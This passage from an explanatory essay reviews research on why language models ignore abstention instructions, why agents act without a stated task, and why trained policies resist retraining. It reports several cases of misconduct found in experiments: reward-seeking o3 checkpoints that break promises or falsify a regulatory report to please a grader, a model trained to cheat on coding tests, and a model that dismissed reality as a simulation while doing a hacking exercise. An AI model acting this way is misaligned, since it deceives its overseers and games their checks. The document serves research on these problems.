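| Tülu 3 8B, released version | 8 | 3 | 82 | 78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 19 | 63 | 66 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66 | 66 | 79 | 80 |

The added line had a very large effect, while the threshold had almost none. Without the line, a stricter threshold even made the 12 checkpoints abstain slightly less. An evaluator who tried only one threshold could easily mistake the effect of the line for prudence. With the line, abstention was already at 93 per cent, which left little room for a further rise, but models with plenty of room, such as Qwen3-14B, also hardly changed.

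Individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question when told to answer only if it is at least 50 per cent sure should also decline it when the threshold is 90 per cent. Moon found reversals on 13.5 per cent of questions on average, and on 40 per cent for the worst checkpoint. Random variation could explain some of these reversals, and stating a threshold might itself change a model's confidence.

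Moon tested whether misjudged confidence was responsible by telling the model how likely its answer was to be correct. On 50 questions, the model saw its own earlier answer with a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%", and had to either give that answer or abstain. At 70 per cent, it should answer if the threshold is 50 per cent and abstain if the threshold is 90 per cent. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

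Misjudged confidence therefore cannot fully explain these models' behaviour. They did better, averaging 0.18, when Moon posed the same choice without a question attached, and the Tülu 3 checkpoints reached 0.30 to 0.51. So some models could partly apply the rule in the abstract but did not do so when a real answer was present. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 even with its own answer present, yet its abstention in the main test rose by only about three points. In Schulz and Scheuber's terms, these models had at least part of the ability but lacked the disposition.

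Some of the models may not have believed the probability Moon stated. Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as that probability. OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the stated probability, so its failure is the clearest case of a model not applying the rule. The test does not settle the question for frontier models, and in three model families the larger version responded more to the threshold.

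Stronger models show signs of the same fault. According to Moon's literature review, Wang and colleagues obtained better scores by applying the threshold themselves to the models' stated confidence, so the estimates contained useful information that the models did not use when deciding. Moon also cites Wu and colleagues (2025), whose models chose better when the researchers split the problem into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected value. These models would presumably not have improved if their habit of answering were unbreakable.

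### What happens when the task disappears?

A warning about penalties does not change the question. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) went further and removed the task itself. They studied agents, which are models that act step by step in an environment. The three text-based environments were a simulated household, a simulated science laboratory and a shopping website.

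The researchers took 400 moments from recorded sessions and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The model could still see the earlier actions, the current situation and the instructions for operating the environment. It could either act or ask the user a question. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol acted without asking what the task was in 81 per cent of its replies in the household, 37 per cent in the laboratory and 95 per cent in the shop.

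How often the models acted depended most on whether the situation suggested a next step. In a "cued" state, for example, the agent has picked up an object and arrived at a closed cupboard, or has selected every option on a product page. In an "unresolved" state, it still has to choose an object, a destination, a product option or a procedure. The table shows how often three of the five models acted, as a percentage of replies.

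| Environment | State | GPT-5.6-Sol | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | Cued | 99.7 | 93.7 | 99.5 |
| Household | Unresolved | 28.9 | 14.3 | 95.4 |
| Laboratory | Cued | 60.2 | 58.4 | 95.8 |
| Laboratory | Unresolved | 1.8 | 13.9 | 92.1 |
| Shop | Cued | 100.0 | 99.8 | 96.4 |
| Shop | Unresolved | 89.2 | 92.2 | 87.8 |

This looks like a cue-triggered response, but the larger models may have had a better reason to act, because earlier actions are evidence about the task. If an agent has just picked up a mug and walked to a cupboard, somebody probably asked for the mug to go there. Unresolved states offer less evidence of this kind, so a sensible agent would also ask more often in them. The small Qwen3-8B acted almost regardless of the state, which is harder to defend.

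The models did not generally mistake "xxxx" for a task. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read the replies, and it judged that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had acknowledged the missing requirements in 920 of its 960 shopping actions. Yet all 920 actions depended on what the customer wanted. In one session, Qwen3.5-Plus selected grey on a page of curtains, noted that nobody had stated a goal, treated its own choice of grey as a likely requirement, and bought the curtains.

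A further experiment tested whether acting on such guesses did any harm. The researchers damaged the task description without deleting it, for example by removing the rule for which box an object belonged in. If the agent asked about the missing requirement, it received the full original task. The five models asked no questions in 82 per cent of 2,250 sessions. GPT-5.6-Sol never asked in the household tasks, and its success rate there fell only from 95 to 90 per cent. In the laboratory tasks its success rate fell from 84 to 52 per cent. It had asked nothing in 59 of the 62 laboratory tasks that it completed with the full description but failed with the damaged one.

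Other tests of 2026 agents also find that they often act when they shouldn't. On the benchmark *AgentAbstain* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 correctly held back in 79 per cent of the cases that called for it, GPT-5 in 70 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 61 per cent. These scores count holding back without saying so as a failure; counting it as a success would raise them to 86, 82 and 76 per cent. Opus 4.7's score falls from 79 to 59 per cent when it must also act in the version of each case that calls for action, so in some cases it held back correctly but failed the task it should have carried out.

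### What happens when the task changes?

With "xxxx" there is no correct action to compare against, so Liu and colleagues also replaced the original task with a complete new one for which the recorded next action was wrong. For example, if the recording showed the agent selecting blue, the new task might ask for red, while the page stayed the same. They measured how often a model still repeated the recorded action.

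They did this at several points while training open models on actions from the three environments. Every training example included the full task description. The table shows the percentage of replies in which some of the models repeated the unsuitable action, before and after training.

| Training | Model | Household | Laboratory | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Qwen3-8B | 0.6 → 14.3 | 0.6 → 6.6 | 7.4 → 12.0 |
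| Supervised fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6 → 42.9 | 0.0 → 16.3 | 0.1 → 19.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Ministral-8B | 6.0 → 55.0 | 2.2 → 33.1 | 4.9 → 22.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | Qwen3-4B | 1.4 → 12.6 | 0.5 → 2.6 | 10.0 → 34.8 |

Fine-tuning made models repeat the unsuitable action more often in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. Replies without a readable action count as not repeating, so a model could raise its rate just by learning the right format. But the rate also rose between training steps 20 and 800 in the same 20 combinations, so learning the format probably doesn't explain the whole increase. After training, most models still repeated the unsuitable action in well under half of their replies.

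The likely reason is that a model can predict a recorded action either by checking what the task requires or by continuing the sequence that the situation suggests. Both methods work equally well as long as each situation comes with a task that fits it, so the training loss does little to favour the first. This is the same problem as the coin that was always on the right. Consistent with this explanation, measurements inside the networks showed that the models attended less to each word of the task description and more to the current situation as fine-tuning went on.

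A model can state the new task correctly and still repeat the action it was trained on, so a failure to read the task doesn't fully explain the fault. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples that restated the task before each action. The model correctly wrote that it had to put two phones in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer, as in the recording. The restatement had become another part of the reply and did not reliably control the action. Of the four explanations, habit fits this case best.

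### Can training make the task matter more?

Liu and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by adding a second term to the training loss. For each example, they take the recorded reply and measure how improbable the model finds it under its own task and under a similar but different task. Call these costs $L_{\text{own}}$ and $L_{\text{other}}$, each an average negative log-probability per word or word fragment. A frozen copy of the model from the start of training supplies the reference costs, marked with a zero. The added term is

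$$0.3\,\max\left(0,\;\ln\frac{L_{\text{other},0}}{L_{\text{own},0}}-\ln\frac{L_{\text{other}}}{L_{\text{own}}}\right)$$

Suppose the model's loss on the recorded reply starts at 2.0 under the reply's own task and 2.4 under the other task, a ratio of 1.2. If training reduces both losses to 0.5, the ordinary loss is much lower, but the ratio has fallen to 1, so the task no longer affects how well the model predicts the reply. The added term is then $0.3\times\ln 1.2$, or about 0.05. It falls to zero once the ratio returns to 1.2 or higher.

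The new term raised average success on unfamiliar kinds of task from 42.5 to 47.6 per cent for Qwen3-8B, from 47.1 to 52.6 per cent for Qwen3-14B and from 36.8 to 40.1 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. The gain depended on the alternative task being similar to the original. Randomly chosen tasks gave about the same results as ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because the recorded reply was already improbable under an unrelated task, so the model had nothing to learn from the contrast.

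In a related method for reinforcement learning, the researchers made some of the low-scoring replies less probable under a similar task as well as the original one. Qwen3-4B's success on unfamiliar tasks rose by 12.7 percentage points in the household and by about 4 in each of the other environments. It repeated the unsuitable action 8.6 per cent of the time instead of 12.6 in the household, and 28.4 instead of 34.8 in the shop. Both shop figures are far above the 10 per cent from before training, so the method only reduced this side effect of training.

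### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If models are told something new about their grader and nothing else, only reward-seeking ones should change their behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using checkpoints that OpenAI saved while training o3 with reinforcement learning. The checkpoints came from a capabilities-focused run without safety training, so they are not the released model.

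The researchers avoided the obvious method of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt. A model may not believe an odd claim, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular kind of quotation mark, or it may recognise the claim as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 read that the grader and the users wanted different coding styles, treated the contrast as a test, and wrote the code in the users' style. Someone who read only the code would have concluded that the model cared about the users.

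Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tuned the models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that presented the preferences as fact. The documents described only what each party rewarded and never showed an AI acting on it, so the model had no behaviour to copy. One copy of a checkpoint learned, for example, that the grader wanted single quotation marks and the users wanted double ones, while another copy learned the reverse. Both copies then did the same coding tasks, which did not mention the preferences.

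The grader and the users must have opposite preferences. If a model learned only that the grader liked single quotation marks, it might infer that users liked them too and adopt them to please the users. Models did make such inferences in early trials. Once the documents say that users want the opposite, a wish to please them can no longer explain why a model adopts single quotation marks.

The researchers mostly measure the difference between the two copies in log-odds. If $R_1$ is the rate of a behaviour when the grader wants it and the other party does not, and $R_2$ is the rate when their preferences are reversed, then

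$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap grew during reinforcement learning whenever the grader was one of the two parties. It changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against an invented European law. The increase was clear in two of the four main evaluations but weaker and less consistent in the other two, and the researchers do not know why.

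Another test had higher stakes than the one on quotation marks. A supervisor makes the model promise not to use an editing tool that it needs to complete its task. The documents taught one copy of the model that the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and taught the other copy the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty | $\Delta$ |
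|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report, the late checkpoint showed a similarly large difference and the early checkpoint showed a small one.

### Why does siding with the grader point to reward-seeking?

The two copies began with identical weights and faced the same tasks, but they behaved differently depending on what they believed the grader wanted. A fixed habit of breaking promises, or of using single quotation marks, would have appeared in both copies. A habit of obeying whoever the documents mention cannot explain the difference either, because each copy read about equal amounts on both parties. No one had rewarded the copies for acting on the new belief. They adjusted their behaviour to a changed outcome without first experiencing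 it, as a goal-directed rat does.

The comparison between checkpoints is less certain than the comparison between copies. Later checkpoints might absorb the documents better, or reason for longer and so recall them more often. Højmark and colleagues examined several explanations of this kind and found that none accounted for the change. The flat results for pairs without the grader are also evidence against these explanations. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, possibly because they drew attention to honesty in general. The small gap at this checkpoint could mean that its behaviour was closer to habit, or that the documents had less influence on how it interpreted the task.

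To check the method, the researchers trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please either the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the intended party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. The researchers think its training had not fully overcome the original model's preference for the grader. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. It shifted towards the grader's preferred way of building lists by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

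This test gives a very different result from the threshold experiments, where models mostly ignored what they read. But Højmark and colleagues changed the model's weights, whereas a hospital can only add text to the context. Their result shows that a model's behaviour can depend on its beliefs about the grader, but not that a sentence in the prompt would change those beliefs.

### Could cues about grading switch the behaviour?

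Training may also teach a model to behave differently in different settings without giving it any general aim of pleasing a grader. The post *RL creates split personas* argues this without new experiments. Suppose that training rewards cheating in some complicated coding tasks. This pushes the model towards cheating in general and also towards cheating in similar tasks. Other training counteracts the general push, but much of the specific one remains. The model then behaves well in ordinary conversation and cheats in tasks that resemble those where cheating was rewarded.

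On this view, signs of how a reply will be graded could act as cues. The post credits Johannes Treutlein with suggesting that models might behave differently depending on whether they think a program or another model will judge their work. For instance, a request for a single final number could prompt a guess, and a request for an essay could prompt flattery or caveats. That would fit the different incentives that the two kinds of grader create, though the post doesn't test the idea.

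The two accounts make different predictions. If a model reasons about its grader, new information about the grader should change its behaviour even when the task looks the same, as it did in the o3 experiment. If it has learned separate responses to separate settings, the appearance of the task should affect its behaviour more than that information does. The post illustrates this with a model trained to reply with a single word fragment whenever a prompt contains "banana". Such a model need not believe that there is a grader who prefers these replies. According to the post, both accounts may be right about different behaviours, but separate responses do not easily explain why models talk more about graders as training proceeds.

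This argument may also explain why a model might not believe a warning. The post discusses an Anthropic report on its model Claude Mythos 5, which was doing a hacking exercise while connected to the real internet. The model noted that publishing a harmful software package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then decided that it was still in a simulation because it did not recognise the certificates securing its connections. If a model earns reward by hacking in simulations and never loses any by mistaking reality for a simulation, training favours the conclusion that everything is simulated. The doctor's warning could fail in the same way if training had rewarded the model for treating medical questions as exam questions.

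### Telling the model how to behave

A user can also give an order without reasons, such as "say so if you aren't sure" or "don't flatter me". For abstention, direct wording works much better than describing the stakes. Moon tried several prompts on the same 500 questions, and the table gives the average abstention rate of the 12 checkpoints. Every prompt except the plain permission stated a 75 per cent threshold or an equivalent penalty.

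| Prompt | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Threshold rule with a request for brevity | 9% |
| Threshold rule, two paraphrases | 10% and 35% |
| Threshold rule, original wording | 20% |
| Rule stated as a points penalty | 24% |
| Permission to abstain, no threshold | 55% |
| Threshold rule with the "I abstain" line | 91% |

These small models can abstain, so training has not made them always guess, but the instruction makes them abstain too much. With the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 50 per cent, they answered only 7 per cent of the questions. Moon also had each model judge its own answers, used questions with known answers to convert those judgements into realistic probabilities, and then applied the threshold from outside the model. With this method, the models could have answered 46 per cent of the questions, with 71 per cent accuracy. The method was clearly better only at the 50 per cent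 threshold. It did worse than the "I abstain" line when Moon calibrated it on one set of questions and applied it to a harder set at a threshold of 75 per cent.

An unrelated instruction can also undo the caution. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 to abstain according to the stated threshold. With the threshold at 75 per cent, the model answered only 1 per cent of the questions, but when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 93 per cent. A hospital that asks for short replies to save its doctors time could therefore bring back the guessing without noticing. This suggests that the models respond more to familiar phrases than to the consequences of an error.

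Permission to ask isn't always enough, either. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested could ask for the missing task but usually went ahead without asking. A reader's comment on *RL creates split personas* suggests interrupting the model to ask whether it is doing what it should. The commenter says models often answer honestly, even in the middle of cheating. This evidence is anecdotal, and a model that answers honestly may still go on cheating.

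An instruction against sycophancy poses a harder problem, because the user who gives it may later push the other way. Yao and colleagues did not test such standing instructions, but their distinction between influence and firmness suggests what a test should measure. "Don't agree just to please me" might make a model give less weight to unsupported claims, or it might only make the model stick to its first answer. Either effect would make the model give in less when the user is wrong, so a researcher would also have to check that it still accepts correct objections. Otherwise the instruction could look as successful as the "I abstain" line does when one counts only abstentions.

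In earlier studies that Yao and colleagues review, chat models dropped a correct answer on 10 to 80 per cent of questions after a user objected, depending on the model and the phrasing. Naming an alternative answer usually adds to the pressure, so a user who wants an independent opinion might do better to leave their own answer out than to state it and ask the model to ignore it. Yao and colleagues did not compare these two approaches.

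Success in the first reply also doesn't guarantee success later in the conversation. Yao and colleagues cite several studies in which repeated objections overturned more answers than a single objection did, including one by Tang and colleagues (2026) with up to 25 turns. A standing instruction remains in the context throughout, but each new objection adds text against it. The only way to judge whether the instruction holds is to compare early and late turns, using the same conversation without the instruction as a control.

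## Why can a policy stay put when training resumes?

An instruction in the context doesn't change the weights, so a developer who wants to remove a trained strategy permanently has to train the model again. Suppose the developer of the doctor's model retrains it with a corrected reward that is higher for "I don't know" than for a wrong dose. The model may still keep guessing for thousands of updates. A policy is sticky if it changes slowly, or not at all, when training resumes under a changed reward.

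### Why does a confident policy learn slowly?

Take a single kind of question with two possible responses, guessing and abstaining. The policy guesses with probability $p$, and abstaining now earns $\Delta$ more reward than guessing. One adjustable number $\theta$, the log-odds of guessing, controls the policy:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

Reinforcement learning moves $\theta$ in the direction that raises the average reward. With a learning rate of $\eta$, it changes at the rate

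$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\eta\,\Delta\,p(1-p)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ measures how much a small change in $\theta$ alters $p$. It is 0.25 when the policy guesses half the time, about 0.01 when it guesses 99 per cent of the time, and 0.001 at 99.9 per cent. The policy therefore learns most slowly when it almost always gives the wrong response. Nearly every reply the grader scores is then a guess, which earns almost exactly the average reward and so barely changes the policy. An abstention would change the policy much more, but the model almost never produces one.

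To find how long the policy takes to fall from $p$ to one half, measure time in units of $1/(\eta\Delta)$ and rewrite $p(1-p)$ as $1/(2+e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta})$. Adding up the time spent at each value of $\theta$ gives

$$T=\int_0^{z}\left(2+e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}\right)d\theta=2z+e^{z}-e^{-z},\qquad z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Undoing the behaviour takes about 13 units of time from a starting probability of 90 per cent, 108 from 99 per cent and 1,013 from 99.9 per cent. When the starting probability is high, the largest term in the formula is $e^z$, which equals the starting odds, so the behaviour takes about ten times as long to undo when the odds are ten times as high.

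This idealized illustration assumes that the steps are very small, that the average reward is known exactly, and that no other question shares this question's weights. If each response has its own adjustable score, as in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026), both scores move and the times are half as long.

The slowness comes from the update rule and doesn't show that the behaviour is deeply rooted in some other sense. Two other rules would move the same policy much faster. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of abstention lowers $\theta$ at the rate $\eta p$, which is close to its maximum of $\eta$ when the model almost always guesses, and $p$ takes $z+1-e^{-z}$ units to fall to one half. Hedge, an algorithm from the theory of repeated games, adds each action's reward to that action's score whether or not the policy took it, and needs only $z$ units. The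 table assumes a reward gap of one so that every column uses the same units.

| Starting share of guesses | Policy gradient | Supervised examples | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 108 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 1,013 | 7.9 | 6.9 |

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compares policy gradient with the Hedge algorithm in a game of matching pennies. The opponent played heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest, and the learner scored by matching. Policy gradient was slow to switch to tails because it had almost stopped playing tails by then. In a version with a third action that always lost, policy gradient's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game, while Hedge's stayed constant. But Hedge needs the reward of every action, which is easy to get in matching pennies but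 hard to get for open-ended text, where a grader normally scores only what the model wrote.

### How can bad alternatives protect a habit?

The useless third action did harm because each response's score moves according to how it compares with the average:

$$\frac{d\theta_a}{dt}=\eta\,\pi(a)\,[\,r(a)-\bar r\,]$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability of response $a$, $r(a)$ is its reward and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. Suppose the doctor's model guesses 98.9 per cent of the time for an average reward of 0.5, produces something unreadable 1 per cent of the time for a reward of 0, and abstains 0.1 per cent of the time for a reward of 1. The unreadable replies pull the average down to 0.4955, so guessing is slightly better than average and its score rises. It rises about nine times as fast as the score for abstaining, because abstaining is so rare, even though its reward is far above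 average.

Mei and Osband call this self-trapping. In one of their simulations, three actions earned rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy began by choosing the best action 1 per cent of the time, the middle one 5 per cent and the worst 94 per cent. By the formula above, the middle action's score at first grows more than four times as fast as the best one's. Policy gradient moved towards a suboptimal action and needed more than 7,000 iterations to escape. A model learning to stop flattering could similarly be slow to move past faint criticism, if faint criticism is common enough to be reinforced before frank criticism.

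In *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021) studied policies that had already settled when the environment suddenly changed. When a policy is nearly certain of its choice, the usual update shrinks towards zero on average and also varies less, so noise in the rewards does little to change the policy. They proposed an update that keeps the variation, and Mei and Osband proposed one that gives more weight to surprising successes. Both updates helped policies escape their old behaviour faster in small problems, though Mei and Osband also constructed a case in which their method fails because several situations share the same weights.

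### Do language models get stuck in this way?

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proved that the update for a prompt becomes very small whenever the replies the model is likely to give all earn about the same reward, even if that reward is poor. The model doesn't have to be 99.9 per cent certain of an exact reply. Language models seldom are, since they can word the same guess in thousands of ways, but if all those versions score zero, the model learns almost nothing from them. The paper names reversing an existing behaviour as one of the situations where this is likely to happen.

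A network might also fail to change because it has lost the capacity to learn. Razin and colleagues separated this from a lack of signal in an experiment with small classifiers. They first trained each network to spread its answers over several labels per example, then made a single label correct. For some examples, the correct label was one the network had learned not to give. There were so few labels that the researchers could calculate the exact update, which ruled out bad luck in sampling. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time. Supervised training quickly brought the same networks to the maximum reward, so they could evidently represent and learn the right answer.

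In a simplified linear model, reinforcement learning provably needs time at least proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the reward's initial standard deviation, while supervised training needs time at most proportional to $\ln(1/\sigma)$. In the guessing-and-abstaining example with a reward gap of one, a policy that guesses 99 per cent of the time has $1/\sigma^2\approx 101$, close to the 108 units in the table.

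The same contrast appeared in text generation with two small models, GPT-2 and T5-base. On questions about stories, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, compared with 0.54 when supervised fine-tuning came first. The higher learning rates and exploration measures the researchers tried did not improve on the 0.10. A supervised phase with 1 per cent of the labelled examples and 40 per cent of the usual steps was enough for the model to reach 96 per cent of the reward it got after the full phase. These models are far smaller than current ones, and the graders were not trained on human feedback.

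The way a developer runs the earlier training can also affect how hard a model is to change. In algorithms such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method for training models to reason, the policy often loses most of its variety early on. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that methods that preserve this variety also leave the model easier to train on further tasks.

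### How does an anchor hold a policy back?

More training would eventually overcome small gradients. It would not overcome a KL penalty, because the penalty changes which policy counts as the best one. The exponential reweighting formula for RLHF reduces to an addition when there are only two kinds of reply:

$$\ln\frac{p^{*}}{1-p^{*}}=\ln\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}+\beta d$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the share of agreeing replies under the reference policy, $p^{*}$ is the share after training, and $d$ is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting. Training adds a fixed amount, $\beta d$, to the reference policy's log-odds of agreeing.

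In the earlier example of sycophancy, training at a pressure $\beta$ of 2 raised agreement from 20 to 65 per cent. Retraining with the reward reversed then lowered it to 3 or 20 per cent, depending on the reference policy. Reversing the reward makes $d$ equal to −1, so in both rows of the table retraining puts the log-odds 2 below those of the reference policy.

| Reference policy | Its share of agreement | Its log-odds | Log-odds after retraining | Share after retraining |
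|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | −1.39 | −3.39 | 3% |
| Trained model | 65% | 0.61 | −1.39 | 20% |

When the trained model is the reference, the second round of training only cancels the first. Optimizing for longer would leave the share at 20 per cent, because that is the optimum. To reach 3 per cent, the developer would have to double the pressure, or make the new model the reference and train again.

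A more committed reference policy moves even less. If the trained model agreed 99.9 per cent of the time, the same retraining would lower that only to 99.3 per cent. Shapira and colleagues likewise note that harmful training barely increases sycophancy in a base policy that is confident whatever the user believes. The penalty therefore preserves both good and bad policies.

Developers have run into this problem in practice even when the reward stayed the same. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes long training runs in which the KL penalty came to dominate the objective and the updates shrank. The developers responded by periodically resetting the reference policy to a recent copy of the model. Each reset lets the policy move a further $\beta d$, so the shifts add up over several rounds.

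A developer could instead keep the original reference and weaken the penalty correspondingly, which has the same ideal solution. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resets worked better than this. The researchers' explanation is that an anchor to the previous round's policy keeps the model near replies that deserve their high scores from the reward model. Dropping the anchor to speed up a correction would therefore give the model more room to exploit errors in the corrected reward.

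According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two training recipes for reasoning models, omit the penalty that ties a model to a fixed anchor and rely on clipping, which limits individual updates. Models trained this way can still have small gradients, and they still learn only from replies they produce.

### What if the model never tries the better response?

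The derivation for guessing and abstaining used the average update, which even very rare abstentions affect slightly. In practice, the developer samples a limited number of replies. If the model abstains once in a thousand replies, only about 6 per cent of batches of 64 contain an abstention, and the rest provide no evidence that abstaining earns more reward.

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied this using a game where they knew exactly what the model had learned before and what it ought to do. The player is in a room with, for example, a locked chest, a key and a hammer. Normally the key opens the chest four times in five and the hammer does nothing. In a changed game, the key never works and the hammer opens the chest. Every failed attempt produces the same message, "nothing", so the player can't tell a jammed key from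 a changed lock. The player gets a reward of 1 for leaving the room within a limited number of steps.

If a share $\nu$ of the chests has changed, then after $k$ failures with the key the probability that this one has changed is

$$b(k)=\frac{\nu}{\nu+(1-\nu)\,0.2^{k}}$$

where 0.2 is the chance that a working key fails. With one attempt left, the key wins with probability $0.8\,(1-b)$ and the hammer with probability $b$, so the hammer is better once $b$ exceeds about 0.44. When 5 per cent of chests have changed, the probability rises from 5 to 21 per cent after one failure and 57 per cent after two, so the player should try the key twice and then switch.

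The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million written records of such games. The player in these records switched to the hammer with probability $b(k)$, choosing in proportion to its belief instead of always taking the better bet. The researchers then trained the models with GRPO, which samples several attempts at the same problem and weights each one by its reward minus the group's average.

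One might expect this to make the models keep choosing the key, since it earns most of the rewards. The table shows how often the models chose the hammer.

| Situation | Probability of a changed lock | Before reinforcement learning | After | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of chests changed, one failure | 21% | 22% | 10% | Key |
| 5% of chests changed, two failures | 57% | 56% | 77% | Hammer |
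| 30% of chests changed, one failure | 68% | 67% | 84% | Hammer |

Reinforcement learning made the models more decisive in favour of whichever choice brought more reward. On new problems, it closed between 74 and 95 per cent of the gap in reward between the original model and the best possible player. It also made their choices reflect the probabilities less accurately, because the models were rewarded for winning, not for matching the odds. This resembles, on a small scale, the overconfidence that right-or-wrong grading produces.

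### How rare is too rare?

Those models already tried the hammer often. The researchers then made timely switching rarer in the records while keeping the rest of the game the same. When the records showed a switch in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch. At 1 in 232 or rarer, none of 90 runs did. In these runs, reinforcement learning cut the small probability that the model had given the hammer by between a quarter and a half. The model kept earning rewards with the key and almost never tried the hammer, so it had little chance to be rewarded for switching.

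The results were close to all-or-nothing. Each model faced nine pairs of obstacle and tool. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch tools on none of the pairs, 53 on all nine, and only 19 on some. In one successful run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general rule of trying the other tool after repeated failures. The researchers suggest that all the obstacles share one mechanism in the network, but they did not examine the network to check.

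Whether a run succeeded depended mainly on how many groups contained at least one attempt that switched and won. The expected number can be worked out before training:

$$D=\sum_i m\left[1-(1-q_i)^{N}\right]$$

Here $q_i$ is the original model's chance of switching and winning in one attempt at problem $i$, $N$ is the number of attempts in a group, and $m$ is the number of times each problem appears. A run had a 10% chance of learning to switch with 10 such groups, a 50% chance with about 35, and a 90% chance with 80.

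We count groups rather than attempts because a second winner in the same group adds little. With a budget of 102,400 attempts, a developer could run 25,600 groups of 4 or 400 groups of 256. If 5 per cent of the chests have changed, the hammer can win in only about 20 of the 400 larger groups. One of 10 runs with groups of 256 took off, compared with 9 of 10 with groups of 4. When the researchers showed the same 400 problems eight times each, all 10 runs took off.

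A response that is too rare to be learned with one training budget may be learned with a larger one. The researchers took the models that had seen a switch in only 1 of 232 decisions and trained them with four and eight times the budget. The models learned to switch in 15 of 20 runs, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. If they had lost the ability to learn, or had been attached to the key in a way that more evidence could not change, the larger budget would have made little difference.

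The researchers also tested whether a failed run makes later training less likely to succeed. When they continued training after a failure, 21 of 30 runs learned the switch, compared with 9 of 10 given the same further training from the original model, a difference they could not distinguish from chance. Dividing one training budget into several fresh starts was clearly worse than using it on a single uninterrupted run. With eight restarts, only 3 of 10 attempts succeeded, compared with 9 of 10 uninterrupted runs. A developer whose retraining does not seem to be working may therefore do better to continue than to start again.

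The threshold of 35 is specific to this game and training recipe. A strong KL penalty towards the original model raised the threshold by about half, and a lower learning rate or a simpler optimizer doubled or tripled it. The models had at most 85 million parameters and a vocabulary of 108 words. The researchers tried to extend the work to OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters, but they could not run the training on it because it won only 60 per cent of unchanged games, losing mostly through replies that were not valid moves.

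### Does the same thing happen with "I don't know"?

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained Granite 3.3, a language model with 2 billion parameters, to abstain. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, and they varied the reward for "I don't know". They prompted the model to abstain unless it was certain.

Before reinforcement learning, the model chose "I don't know" on 6.6 per cent of medical multiple-choice questions that offered it as an option. Training with a reward of zero for abstaining raised this to 78 per cent, and a reward of 0.3 raised it to 100 per cent. On open-ended mathematics problems, the model abstained only 0.03 per cent of the time before reinforcement learning. After training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, which makes abstaining worthwhile whenever the model is less than 37.5 per cent sure, it never abstained,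 although it still got 34 per cent of the answers wrong.

The researchers attribute this to a lack of exploration, which is consistent with how rarely the model abstains. At a rate of 0.03 per cent, one pass through 8,000 problems with eight replies each would contain about 19 abstentions. That would be too few for an even chance of the policy changing if the threshold from the key-and-hammer game applied here, which nobody has shown. An abstention also teaches the model to abstain only if it scores better than the other replies in its group.

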